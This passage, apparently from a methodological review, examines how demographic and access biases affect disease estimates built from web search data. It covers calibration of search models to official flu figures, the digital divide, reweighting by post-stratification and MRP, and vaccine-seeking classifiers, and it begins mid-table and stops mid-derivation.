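| 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.30% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 6% | 4% | 0.24% | 2.8% |
| 6% | 2% | 4% | 0.36% | 5.2% |

The true rate is 4% in each of the last three rows. The estimate should rise by 2 points, but it rises by 0.8 when the outbreak is confined to B and by 3.2 when it is confined to A. The model would have had a perfect record in earlier seasons, since nothing in them could have exposed the fault.

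Refitting to new official figures would help only temporarily. Suppose a refit raised all estimates in proportion, so that the model gave 4% during the outbreak in B. If the outbreak then spread to A and 6% of both groups were ill, the model would give about 8.6%. Someone who knew that A makes 80% of the searches could reweight the groups instead, but calibration does not use that information.

### How well the conditions hold

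Calibration works even if groups have different illness rates, as long as those rates change by the same proportion. CDC's figures by age for October 2025 show at most a modest departure from this pattern. Influenza-like illness rose from 5.3% to 6.3% of visits for children under five, a 19% increase, and the three age groups between 5 and 64 saw increases of 13% to 22%. The figure for people aged 65 and over stayed at 0.6%, but rounding could hide an increase of up to 18%.

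Differences between years are a more serious problem. The age mix of flu patients probably differed between the 2009 pandemic and the winter of 2012–13, so the ratio between the groups' rates is unlikely to stay the same from one epidemic to the next. Localised outbreaks are more like the example of A and B, because an infection can spread through one community for weeks before it reaches another.

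The argument also holds only if each group's share of searches stays stable, or if the groups search alike and are equally ill. Suppose that B's searches respond half as strongly to illness as A's, and that B's share of all searches grows from 20% to 50%. If 2% of both groups are ill throughout, the line fitted before the change would estimate 1.7%. The error is noticeable but small for such a large change in who is searching, and refitting could remove it if the shift were gradual.

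People's search habits at a given level of illness may change faster than the demographics of the people searching. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that searches for COVID-19 and its symptoms correlated highly with hospitalisations. Yet adding them to a forecasting model helped only marginally while hospitalisations were rising, and made the forecasts worse at the peak and during the decline. This suggests that the relation between searches and hospitalisations changed during a wave, though possibly for reasons unrelated to demographics. For example, people may look up a disease less once they know its symptoms.

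A good fit in the past does not prove that these conditions will continue to hold. In the Dutch work on consumer confidence, the researchers looked for cointegration, which means that two series wander over time but share the same underlying trend. *Social media as a data source for official statistics* suggests that cointegration could serve as an argument that a biased source represents the population, but also warns that nothing guarantees the correlation will last. A random sample does not depend on such a correlation, because the way statisticians draw it justifies conclusions about the population.

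Zagheni and Weber (2015), in *Demographic research with non-representative internet data*, recommend calibrating online data to official statistics, on the assumption that the bias varies in regular ways between places, between groups and over time. Where no official figures exist, they suggest comparing changes instead of levels, since a constant bias then cancels out. They have no solution for a bias that varies unpredictably where there are no official figures for recalibration. Hsiao, Fiorio and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the bias of digital data*, build on this approach for migration by using official statistics to model how the bias varies by place and time.

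### When the official figures miss the same people

Priedhorsky and colleagues do not accept the official figures as the truth, although the discussion so far has. The usual reading of ILINet's figures assumes that the share of patients with flu symptoms equals the rate of new infections in the population. They write that epidemiologists know this assumption is doubtful and so pay more attention to changes in the figures than to their levels.

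Clinics miss many cases. According to *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance*, most of the influenza-like illnesses volunteers reported in the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 involved no contact with health care. This alone does little harm to calibration. The volunteers' illness rates still correlated strongly with other national measures of flu, as we would expect if clinics missed a fairly constant proportion of cases.

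Official figures become skewed when the proportion of sick people who seek care differs between groups. *Use of Medical Care during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Navarre, Spain* followed people who fell ill after someone in their household had confirmed flu. About two-thirds sought care, and adults and adolescents did so less often than children, so figures based on medical visits overstate children's share of flu cases. Poverty can also skew the figures. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* found that the poorest patients were less likely to attend the hospitals that report outbreaks, and that over 30% of people with severe or fatal illness never saw a qualified provider.

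In a hypothetical rich district, 2% of people have flu and 60% of them see a doctor. In a poor district, 4% have flu and 30% of them see a doctor. Clinics in both districts therefore record flu in 1.2% of the population. A search model that reproduces these figures exactly has an RMSE of zero and shows no difference between the districts, although flu is twice as common in the poor one. If only 20% of the poor district's patients saw a doctor, the model would show less flu there than in the rich district.

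ILINet's use of percentages offers partial protection. If poorer people go to the doctor half as often as others for every condition, the percentage for their district is still correct. It is too low if they skip the doctor for flu in particular, perhaps because they cannot take time off for an illness that will pass. Even when the percentage is correct, a poor district supplies fewer visits, so it counts for less when visits from all districts are pooled.

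*Health inequities in influenza transmission and surveillance* (Zipfel, Colizza and Bansal, 2021) reports a reversal of this kind in medical insurance claims from 25 US states. The raw claims showed less influenza-like illness in counties with a larger share of poor residents. A statistical model then allowed for differences in how much of each county the database covered and how readily people sought care. It estimated more illness among poorer residents where more of the population was poor.

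The two comparisons differ in more than the correction. The first covers everyone in a county, while the second covers only poorer people and depends on the model's assumptions. But hospital data point the same way. Zipfel and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most impoverished areas had twice as many flu hospitalisations as those with the least poverty. Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020) point out in *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* that poorer people may be largely unable to use the outpatient clinics ILINet relies on.

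Calibration can even discard useful information in search data. The survey by Wojcik and colleagues showed that many people look up their symptoms without seeing a doctor. If some queries come mainly from people who cannot afford a doctor, those queries will track clinic visits poorly, so a regression will give them small coefficients or none. Calibration is supposed to reduce the weight of over-represented men, but here it would reduce the weight of people whom the clinics already miss.

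Defenders of calibration can fairly reply that the objection concerns the official figures and would apply even without search data. For some purposes, the official figures also measure the right thing. A hospital planning its staffing needs to know how many patients will come, and people who stay at home do not affect that number. Priedhorsky and colleagues make this point, but they also propose telephone surveys of the general population to reach people who never seek care, and they advise researchers to check a model against more than one set of reference data.

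The objection applies less to the Dutch unemployment model because its reference data come from a random sample of addresses, but it still applies to some extent because people can refuse to take part. *Social media as a data source for official statistics* raises the possibility that a survey and an online source agree because they miss the same kinds of people.

### A national total and its parts

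Calibration works much better for a national total than for the groups within it. Suppose that B's illness rate is always twice A's. The fitted line will give the exact total, even though B makes only a fifth of the searches. But the signal is a single number each week, so a researcher can work out B's rate from it only by assuming that the ratio still holds. An outbreak confined to B would change that ratio.

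An error in a small group also barely changes the national figure, even when no other group's error cancels it out. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model underestimates its illness rate by two percentage points, the national estimate is only 0.1 points too low. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Representation Bias in Data* that a system can perform well overall and still fail for groups with little data.

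One response is to fit the model separately for each district or group, using whatever survey data exist there. The method that Markwitz and colleagues extend, the Fay–Herriot model, takes a weighted average of the survey result for an area and a prediction from other data, such as searches. In its simplest form, the weight on the survey result is:

weight = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the real differences between areas that the prediction does not explain, and E is the variance of the survey's sampling error. If E is nine times V, as it might be in a district with few respondents, the survey gets 10% of the weight and the prediction gets 90%. The estimates for the smallest groups therefore depend most on the search data.

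Markwitz and colleagues warn that ignoring errors in the online data can bias the result and, if the errors are large enough, make it worse than the survey alone. Their correction for these errors assumes that the online measure is right on average in every area. This assumption holds for random noise in a search index but fails when a district has too few searches because many residents are offline, unless the other districts have the same shortfall and the fitted line can account for it.

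## The view that the people most at risk are least visible in search data

Critics of search-based monitoring worry more about its accuracy for particular groups than for the country as a whole. Poorer and older people tend to have more illness, and poorer people often breathe dirtier air. Both groups are also less likely to be online, and those who are online may be less likely to look up a symptom. A health department that judges need by searches will therefore underestimate it in the places where it is greatest, and will send tests, nurses and warnings elsewhere.

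In *Widening Disparities in Online Information Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a 2021 preprint from Microsoft and the University of Washington, Suh, Horvitz and colleagues describe the social inequalities behind this argument. They cite research that found three times the infection rate and six times the death rate in predominantly Black US counties as in predominantly white ones, and other research in which better-off people benefited more from the internet than poorer people with the same access. Sociologists call such differences in skill and use the second-level digital divide, and they appear in search data as behaviour bias.

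Two hypothetical districts show how these biases could mislead a health department:

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Residents with flu | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of residents who use the search engine | 90% | 60% |
| Share of those users who search when they have flu | 40% | 20% |
| People with flu who search | 360 | 240 |
| The same, per 1,000 users | 8 | 8 |

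If the department hands out 600 test kits in proportion to the number of people searching, the richer district gets 360 kits for 1,000 patients and the poorer one gets 240 for 2,000. Dividing flu searches by all searches, as Google Trends does, helps a little because offline residents are missing from both numbers, so poor internet access no longer makes a district look healthy. But if users in both districts search equally often, the districts have the same index even though flu is twice as common in the poorer one. The index also leaves out the poorer district's 20,000 offline residents, who may be sicker than their neighbours.

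Fitting a separate model to each district's official figures would remove a constant gap of this kind, but few districts have such figures, and clinics may miss the same people. The critics' case therefore depends on how large the gaps in access and searching are.

### Who is offline and who looks up health questions

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that publishes the standard figures on internet access, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The gap is widest by national income, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Even if every internet user in low-income countries searched, about two-thirds of the population there would be missing from the data. Worldwide, 82% of urban and 63% of rural residents are online, as are 79%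 of men and 74% of women. People aged 15 to 24 are more likely to be online (86%) than everyone else (74%).

Far fewer people are offline in rich countries. According to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026), 4% of people in the European Union did not use the internet in 2025, though around 10% of people in Croatia, Greece and Portugal had never used it. These figures cover ages 16 to 74, so they leave out the oldest people, who are probably the least connected.

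However, being online is not the same as looking things up. In the EU, 94% of people had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 60% reported using it to find information on health. The gap is similar in the United States, where Wang and Cohen (2023), in *Health Information Technology Use Among Adults*, analysed interviews with a representative sample of 14,020 adults from the second half of 2022:

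| Group | Looked for health information online in the past 12 months |
|---|---|
| All adults | 58.5% |
| Women | 63.3% |
| Men | 53.5% |
| Ages 18–29 | 62.7% |
| Ages 30–44 | 67.2% |
| Ages 75 and over | 36.3% |
| White | 63.4% |
| Asian | 60.1% |
| Black | 49.0% |
| Hispanic | 46.2% |

Lack of access explains only a small part of this. In the same survey, 41.5% of adults had not looked up anything about health, but only 6.7% lacked internet access, so more than four-fifths of those who had not looked did have access. For the United States, at least, critics who stress the digital divide in its original sense, of who has a connection, focus on the smaller problem.

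The differences by age and race also persist among people with similar internet habits. *Examining Individuals' Use of the Internet for Health Care Activities Over Time* uses several years of data from the same national survey to compare odds, meaning the share of a group that looked things up divided by the share that did not. With frequency of internet use and other characteristics held constant, Black respondents had 0.77 times the odds of White respondents, and older adults had 0.65 times the odds of younger ones. Women had 1.69 times the odds of men.

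Wang and Cohen give no breakdown by income or schooling, but other surveys suggest that schooling matters a great deal. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 US adults about seven sources of health information. The gap between more and less educated people was widest for major health websites, such as WebMD. In Brazil, *Digital Exclusion Among People Experiencing Homelessness and Residents of Urban Communities* groups people by sex, race, schooling, income and use of public health care, then estimates each group's chance of having looked for information about COVID-19 online. The estimate was 14% for Black or Brown men with no schooling and low incomes who used the public health system, and 85% for one group of well-educated white men. The second group had only 11 members, but the lower end of its uncertainty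 range, 73%, is still far above the upper end of the first group's, 23%.

Some of the education gap has little to do with the internet. According to *Frequency of Internet Use and Cancer Information Seeking Among U.S. Adults*, 25% of people who had left school by the eleventh grade had ever looked for information about cancer from any source, compared with 51% of all adults. Giving everyone a fast connection would probably not close this gap.

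### Illness pushes the other way

The critics' argument is weaker for people at risk than for poor and old people, because being ill or unable to see a doctor is itself a reason to search. Raudenská and Link (2026), in *Structural Inequalities in Online Health Information Seeking*, analysed surveys of 35,592 people in 32 countries. The odds of looking up health information rose with education (an odds ratio of 1.46) and fell with age (0.66), as the critics would expect. But people with recent health problems had 1.62 times the odds of others, and people who had gone without medical care they needed had 1.38 times the odds. Similarly, in the long-running US survey, respondents who had asked for cheaper medicines to save money had 1.55 times the odds of those who had not.

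A poor woman with a persistent cough and no insurance belongs to some groups that search less and others that search more. These figures don't show which effect is stronger for her.

The figures also represent people who are online better than those who are not. Raudenská and Link had to drop about a quarter of their original 48,302 respondents, who had missing answers, partly because people without internet access could not rate how useful the internet was to them. The people they dropped were older, less educated and in poorer health than the rest. Need seems to increase searching among people who can search, but the needs of people who can't search do not affect the data.

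Coverage bias and behaviour bias have opposite effects on women's share of health search data. Women are less likely than men to be online worldwide, but more likely to look up health questions. Raudenská and Link found that women's lead in health searches was minimal in the less developed countries of their sample and substantial in the most developed ones, though they describe this result as exploratory. Search data might therefore under-represent women in a poor country and over-represent them in a rich one, and a correction developed in the United States could make an estimate for a poorer country worse.

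A search signal depends on how many searches a group makes per illness, which none of these surveys measures. They record whether someone looked up health information in the past year, or how often in general, so a person who checked a vaccine appointment once may count the same as one who searches at every symptom. The surveys also define health information differently. Raudenská and Link found that 60% of people in the Philippines and 98% in Israel had looked up health information, but they included searches about healthy living, stress and vaccination. The 58.5% for American adults comes from a single question, so it does not show that Americans search less than Filipinos.

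### Places and languages that drop out

Google Trends hides rare terms, and researchers with fuller data drop places with few searches because a handful of queries might identify the people who made them. *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which used Bing data, kept only ZIP codes with at least 100 queries a month, removing 5,965 of 42,632.

The excluded ZIP codes make up much less than a seventh of the country. Even if every one had come close to the limit, they would have added only about 0.02% to the 35.7 billion queries in the study. Many ZIP codes also belong to post office boxes or single organisations and have no residents. The remaining ZIP codes had almost the same median income, age and internet access as the country as a whole.

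Far more places drop out of the data when a researcher looks for a single illness. Wojcik and colleagues estimated that about 12 in every million Bing searches were related to flu. At that rate, a ZIP code that just passed the limit, with 100 searches a month, would produce one flu search in about 70 years. The average ZIP code in the Bing study had about 69,000 searches a month in the sample, which implies less than one flu search a month. Even with an average of one a month, more than a third of months would have none by chance, so a month without flu searches is not evidence that people are well.

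Researchers can get around a minimum number of searches by merging places or combining several months of data. But when a small town is merged with a city, the estimate mostly reflects the city, and combining months loses the speed that made search data attractive. A minimum number of searches also disadvantages places with poor internet access more than a minimum population would. If people who search do so equally often, a town where half the residents search needs twice the population of a town where everyone does to reach the minimum.

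Searches in other languages can also go uncounted, which is harder to notice. The Bing study sorted queries by matching them against written patterns, and its published examples of symptom searches, such as "blurred vision", are in English. An English pattern would miss "visión borrosa" but catch "diabetes" or "coronavirus", which are spelled the same in Spanish. Symptom counts could therefore miss more Spanish speakers than disease counts do. Google's symptom data set merges languages, which should reduce the problem for the languages it recognises.

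The choice of search engine can also matter. Many people in Russia use Yandex instead of Google. *Internet Search Patterns of Human Immunodeficiency Virus and the Digital Divide in the Russian Federation* (Zheluk, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) compared searches there for the Russian terms for "HIV" and "AIDS" with official HIV prevalence. For "HIV", the correlation was 0.88 on Yandex and 0.67 on Google. Researchers who relied on Google, as most do elsewhere, would have judged searches a much poorer guide to HIV than they were.

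Zheluk and colleagues then asked whether differences in searching between regions reflected who was online there. They used principal component analysis, which finds sets of variables that vary together, on each region's searches for "HIV", age structure, education, income, broadband prices and degree of urbanisation. Searching varied with age and education in the component that accounted for the largest share of the variation, about a third. Income and broadband prices dominated a separate component.

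This result gives the critics some support, because it suggests that regional differences in HIV searches partly reflect age and education. But such an analysis can't show whether regions with a certain age and education profile search more because more of their residents are online or because more of them have reason to worry about HIV. The high correlation on Yandex also counts against the strongest form of the critics' view. HIV in Russia was heavily concentrated among people who injected drugs, a disadvantaged group, yet searches still followed HIV prevalence. Most of those searches probably came from other people, such as relatives, students and people awaiting a test, so search data can reflect HIV in a group even when others do most of the searching.

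In the United States, some of the people critics worry about take their health questions to sources other than search engines, so those questions don't appear in search logs. Pasquini and colleagues found that people without health insurance were more likely than the insured to get health information from social media and AI chatbots. According to the health research organisation KFF, 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less use social media for this purpose at least monthly.

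### Who types "I have"

Access and general habits are only indirect evidence of behaviour bias. Yom-Tov (2018), in *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection*, measured it directly in search queries. Researchers who study patients through search logs often select people who state their own illness, as Hochberg and colleagues did. Yom-Tov collected a month of Bing queries from March 2018 that contained "I have" or "been diagnosed with" followed by any of 5,521 conditions, excluding questions such as "do I have". Bing's registered users had given their age and sex.

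Women made 50% more of these queries than expected, and men made 36% fewer. In the later journal version, Yom-Tov gives the figure for women as 53%.

Yom-Tov attributes the imbalance largely to wording. Ordinary queries are about three words long, but those that revealed a condition averaged 13. Women made about 25% more queries of ten words or more, and queries of two to four words were about 5% more common among men. The same pattern appeared in data from a consumer panel whose members used several search engines, so it does not seem to be specific to Bing. A researcher who looks for full sentences will therefore find more women, and one who counts short keywords such as "flu symptoms" may find slightly more men, even if both sexes are equally ill.

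The 50% excess is probably relative to Bing's users or traffic rather than the American population, because the two 2018 figures are consistent only if women made up about 42% of the baseline. Women would then have made about 63% of the revealing queries, which is about a quarter more than their half of the population. Some of that excess may also reflect real illness, since yeast infections and pregnancy were among the ten most common conditions.

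Yom-Tov's comparison with cancer statistics addresses that last problem. For 18 cancers with at least 20 searchers each, it compares the ratio of men to women among searchers with the known ratio among patients. If searchers resembled patients, the searchers' ratio would rise by about 1 for each rise of 1 in the patients' ratio. It rose by 0.5. The patients' ratios explained only 35% of the variation in the searchers' ratios, though some of that variation must be due to chance when a cancer can have as few as 20 searchers.

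In the journal version, Yom-Tov also showed that models trained on skewed groups of patients can detect disease better for some people than for others. For example, if most of the people who announce a cancer are women, a model learns the searches that women make in the months before diagnosis and is less likely to flag a man who describes the same symptom differently. Methods that identified patients using information beyond the announcement produced less skewed groups.

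This is good evidence that the choice of queries can distort who gets counted, but the under-represented group was men, which is not the pattern the critics describe. Query length was unrelated to income, which Yom-Tov could check in the consumer panel. Older people on Bing made more condition-revealing queries relative to their other searches than younger people did, perhaps because they are ill more often. This kind of data misses older people who don't use a search engine, but those who do may be quite visible in it.

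### Searching in poorer areas during the pandemic

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the spring of 2020, when people across the United States had reason to look up health information in the same few weeks. *Disparate Impacts on Online Information Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Suh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2022), first released as a preprint, used 55 billion Bing interactions from 25,150 ZIP codes.

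The researchers divided the ZIP codes at a median household income of about $55,000. Poorer areas also differ from richer ones in race, schooling and much else, so they paired each richer ZIP code with a poorer one that was otherwise similar. For each ZIP code, they took the share of queries about health conditions such as diabetes, cancer and coronavirus, and compared it with the same period of 2019 to remove seasonal effects. They then subtracted any difference that already existed in January and February 2020 to isolate the change that came with the pandemic.

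Health searching rose everywhere, but the increase was more than 200 percentage points smaller in the poorer ZIP codes (confidence interval 152 to 287). Suh and colleagues calculate that someone who made one such query per month before the pandemic would make about ten in a richer area and about eight in a poorer one, so the increase was about a fifth smaller in poorer areas. Areas with more Hispanic residents, more unemployment or denser populations also had smaller increases in the first four weeks.

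This finding matters more for calibration than the survey figures do. If poorer areas always search a fifth less, a model fitted to past data can correct for the difference. But the researchers removed every difference that existed before the emergency, so the gap they found opened during it. A model fitted to data from the winter of 2019 could not have allowed for it.

Schooling had the opposite effect. In ZIP codes where 21% or fewer of residents had a bachelor's degree, health searches rose by over 70 percentage points more than in better-educated ones (confidence interval 31 to 117). Most poor areas are also less educated, so in a typical poor area the two effects would partly offset each other. The matching estimates the effect of income with other factors held equal, but a health department needs to know how far off its figure is for an actual neighbourhood, where other factors differ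 too.

A group's visibility in search data can depend on the topic. Searches about unemployment rose by 3,026% in ZIP codes with larger Black populations and by 1,365% in similar ones with smaller Black populations. A few weeks later, searches about financial help, such as stimulus cheques, rose much less in the areas with larger Black populations than in the others. Suh and colleagues also found patterns in visits to unemployment websites that did not appear in official claims. Contrary to the critics' concern, searches may in this case have revealed need among people the official system had not reached.

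ZIP-code data cannot show whether the people searching were ill. The "health condition" queries included searches for coronavirus, and in March 2020 far more people were curious or frightened than infected. A smaller increase in poorer areas could mean that sick people there searched less, or that healthy people there were less interested in the news or had less time to read it because they were still going out to work. Only the first explanation would mean that the data missed illness in poorer areas. If healthy people in rich areas were doing most of the extra searching, an estimate of illness based on these searches would be too high for rich areas and roughly right for poor ones. The preprint's title refers to "widening disparities", but the published paper is more restrained and says that such differences "frame important questions" about their consequences.

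### Evidence that the groups differ little

Two results suggest that demographic differences among searchers may be small. The first comes from *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which correlates the share of a ZIP code's residents who used Bing with the ZIP code's characteristics. The strongest correlation, with the share of homes that residents owned, was only −0.058. The correlation was 0.021 with median income and −0.007 with the share of people below the poverty line. The researchers concluded that their data were not strongly biased towards any one group.

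The correlation between Bing use and internet access was only 0.019, which makes that conclusion doubtful. Taken literally, it would mean that having the internet makes almost no difference to whether people use a search engine. More likely, the measure of Bing use was too noisy to detect much. The researchers counted anonymous identifiers rather than people, and someone with computers at home and at work may have two. ZIP codes full of offices would also appear to have many users per resident. Noise of this kind pushes every correlation towards zero, including any with income or age.

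Even a precise measure would compare places rather than people. Suppose 40% of younger people and 10% of older people use Bing, and a quarter of the residents are older in nearly every ZIP code. Then about 32% of residents use Bing nearly everywhere, and the correlation between Bing use and age across ZIP codes will be tiny even though younger people are four times as likely to use it.

The survey by Wojcik and colleagues avoids this problem because it linked individuals' browsing to their own reports of symptoms. It remains the most direct evidence on whether equally ill people search equally often, and it found no significant differences by race or education. If that result held for the whole population, much of the critics' case would not apply to flu, at least among people who are online.

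The way the researchers chose their respondents weakens this result, however. They invited one set of panel members who had made flu-related searches or visited health websites, and a second set who had not, matched on how much they searched overall. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of symptoms, but if less educated people search less in general, and therefore less about flu, the matching removes that difference. The result applies to people of different races and education levels who search about equally often. Of the 5,180 people invited, 13% took part, and they had to recall symptoms from up to several months earlier.

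The small sample is an even bigger problem here, because a difference in how strongly groups respond to the same illness is much harder to detect than a difference in how often they search. Based on a rough calculation from the survey's confidence interval for the effect of symptoms, if the sample were split into two equal groups, one group's response would have to be more than twice the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. For a minority that made up an eighth of the sample, the ratio would have to exceed three. The difference the survey found between fathers and mothers was detectable only because it was very large.

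Wojcik and colleagues' sample of 654 would not have revealed a response one-fifth weaker, a difference about the size of the income gap that Suh and colleagues found in 2020. By the same calculation, detecting that difference in a minority of that size would take at least 19,000 respondents, nearly the entire panel of 20,000 from which the sample was drawn.

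## The view that the bias can be measured and corrected

Some researchers want to correct search data with weights, as pollsters routinely do when a sample has too many graduates or too few young men. They agree with the critics that searchers are unrepresentative, but think they can adjust for the bias if they know how large it is. *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* describes searchers as a demographically biased sample that changes over time, whose members choose their own questions and answer as often as they like. It proposes continuously reweighting the data to match a known population.

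The basic tool is post-stratification, which means estimating a quantity for each population group and then averaging, with weights equal to the groups' census shares. A researcher can get the same result by giving every search a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of searches

In the earlier example, groups A and B each made up half the population, but A made 80% of the searches. Each of A's searches therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of B's gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. When an outbreak in B leaves 2% of A and 6% of B ill, flu searches make up 0.2% of A's searches and 0.4% of B's. The overall share is:

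without weights: 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.24%

with weights: 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.2% + 2.5 × 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.30%

The fitted line turns 0.24% into an estimate of 2.8% ill and 0.30% into the true 4%. The same weights give 4% if the outbreak is in A instead, so nobody has to wait for new official figures and refit the model.

This correction works only if the researcher knows which group each search came from. Google Trends users don't, and researchers inside a search company often know only the ZIP code. Medical records are easier to correct because they usually give the patient's age and sex. *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node* describes how a US network post-stratified the records of about 800,000 adults to estimate how common high blood pressure is.

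The two groups must also search alike when they are equally ill. Suppose illness raises flu searching only half as much in B as in A. With 6% of B ill, flu searches then make up 0.25% of B's searches. A weighted model fitted to past seasons would estimate 3.3%, and an unweighted one 2.4%. Weighting removes more than half of the error, but removing the rest would require knowing how much each group searches when ill. That amount may depend on the list of queries, since Yom-Tov found that women and younger people tend to write longer queries.

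Finally, the members of a group who search have to be representative of those who don't. Giving older searchers more weight helps if older people who are offline get flu about as often as those who search. If those offline get it more often, the estimate will still be too low. Weighting also can't correct for a group in which nobody searches, because there is no data to weight.

### The cost in noise

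Large weights magnify random variation in the counts. Suppose that B makes 2% of the searches in a town, so each of B's searches gets a weight of 25 and each of A's gets about 0.5. In a typical week, people in the town make 100 flu searches, 98 from A and two from B. After weighting, B's two searches count as much as A's 98, and a third search from B would raise the weighted total by a quarter.

Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size:

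effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the original example, 1,000 weighted searches give an estimate only as precise as 640 unweighted ones would, which makes the typical random error about 25% larger. In the town where B makes 2% of the searches, 1,000 weighted searches are only as precise as 78 unweighted ones, and the random error is about 3.6 times as large. The billions of queries in a search log reduce this error less than one might expect, because only about 12 in a million Bing searches concern flu.

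Reweighting survey data can reduce noise without reducing bias. Iachan, Pierannunzi and colleagues (2016), in *National weighting of data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS)*, tested six ways of producing national estimates by reweighting a large US telephone survey on health that each state runs separately. All six gave less noisy results than simply pooling the state samples, but only some also reduced the estimated bias, which the researchers judged by comparison with another national health survey.

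Shahbazi and colleagues point out that even an unbiased random sample contains few members of a small minority, so a model has little data about them to learn from.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Political scientists face a similar problem when they estimate opinion in a small state from a national poll that may have reached only a few dozen people there. They often use multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which supplements sparse data for one group with data from similar groups. Wojcik and colleagues applied MRP to flu searches on Bing.

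They started with the choice of queries, which Google Flu Trends had left to a computer. Trained coders read their survey panel's queries and marked those likely to come from someone with symptoms or looking for a diagnosis, such as "what are the symptoms of the flu?". They set aside queries about news and history, such as "Obama sore throat" and "Spanish flu". The coders agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.87 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Software then searched Bing's logs for queries with similar meanings, and the coders labelled those too.

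Next, the researchers used data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to sort ZIP codes into 3,131 cells by state, age, share of residents with a college education and number of children per household. One cell might contain Minnesota ZIP codes with residents of a similar age that rank in the top quarter of the country for college graduates and the bottom quarter for children per household.

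For each day, they took all queries from the latest three days that contained a flu-related term and estimated the chance P that such a query was about symptoms:

logit(P) = constant + income + state + education + age + children + (education × age)

Each term on the right is an adjustment for the ZIP code the query came from. In the model, the adjustments for different states, for example, follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a width estimated from the data. Adjustments based on few queries therefore stay close to zero. If a cell has only three queries, all about symptoms, and the share in similar cells is 40%, the model's estimate will be much closer to 40% than to the cell's raw share of 100%.

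This reduces the noise, but it assumes that a cell with few queries resembles other cells with the same listed characteristics. A poor immigrant neighbourhood and a student district may have similar incomes and ages but very different rates of flu. The fewer searches people in a place make, the more its estimate depends on data from other places, so the model is most likely to miss unusual illness in the places critics worry about most.

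The last step is post-stratification:

state estimate = Σ Nⱼŷⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here ŷⱼ is the estimated share of symptom queries in cell j. According to the article, Nⱼ is the number of ZIP codes in that cell, not the number of people. In a state with ten rural ZIP codes of 1,000 residents each and ten urban ones of 30,000 each, the rural ZIP codes would get half the weight although they hold 3% of the population. Weighting by population would be closer to what post-stratification is supposed to do.

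The quantity being averaged also limits what the weights can correct, because it is the share of flu-related queries that concern symptoms rather than the number of such queries per resident. If older people with flu make half as many searches as younger people, but the same proportion of those searches are about symptoms, ŷ will be the same for both. The weights then correct for the mix of places in Bing's data but not for older people searching less.

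### What the weighting added to flu estimates

Wojcik and colleagues added the weighted series to a seasonal time-series model, which estimates flu from its levels in recent weeks and at the same time in earlier years. They tested the model on 123 weeks between 2015 and 2017. When the official figures were one week old, adding the search data reduced the RMSE for national ILI from 0.261 to 0.234 percentage points, or by 10%. When they were two weeks old, it reduced the RMSE from 0.456 to 0.386, or by 15%.

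This shows that the searches helped, but not that the weights did. For the country as a whole, the researchers tried unweighted searches only in a different kind of model, so the 10% could come from the hand-picked queries, the weights or both.

The state tests do allow a comparison, because they ran the same model with and without the weighting. Few states published suitable data, so the researchers used New Mexico, Delaware, New York and Washington, DC. The reference data were weekly counts of positive flu tests. The errors below are RMSEs in numbers of cases, for forecasts one week ahead except in the last column.

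| Place | Past cases only | With unweighted searches | With weighted searches | Change due to weighting | Change due to weighting, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 97.7 | 82.5 | 78.7 | −5% | −11% |
| Washington, DC | 32.9 | 27.4 | 26.6 | −3% | −2% |
| Delaware | 58.3 | 58.4 | 54.3 | −7% | −7% |
| New York | 643.2 | 513.8 | 503.3 | −2% | +2% |

In three of the four places, adding unweighted searches reduced the error by 15% to 20%, and weighting them reduced it by only a few per cent more. In Delaware, searches helped only after the researchers weighted them. The article describes the weighted model as the best in every case, but in New York the unweighted searches did slightly better for forecasts two weeks ahead. Differences of 2% or 3% could easily be due to chance.

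Even the larger improvements may have little to do with demographics. MRP both smooths and reweights the data, and Wojcik and colleagues think both helped. New Mexico and Delaware have small populations, so their search data are probably noisy, and smoothing would improve the data even if Bing's users perfectly represented each state's population. A third version of the model, with smoothing but no census weights, would have separated the two effects.

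### Dividing by coverage

Flu researchers have to guess how many people are ill from a small rise in searching. Vaccination is an easier case, because many people who want a vaccine look for an appointment online and a search company can count them. Chang, Fourney and Horvitz (2024), in *Measuring vaccination coverage and concerns of vaccine holdouts from web search logs*, the journal version of the Bing study described earlier, set out exactly how such a count can go wrong. For any region:

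share of residents flagged = coverage × [rate × TPR + (1 − rate) × FPR]

Coverage is the share of residents who use Bing, and the rate is the share who really sought the vaccine. A classifier is a program that uses Bing users' queries and clicks to flag those who seem to be seeking it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it flags a Bing user who is seeking the vaccine, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it flags one who isn't.

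Dividing both sides by coverage leaves:

share of Bing users flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × rate

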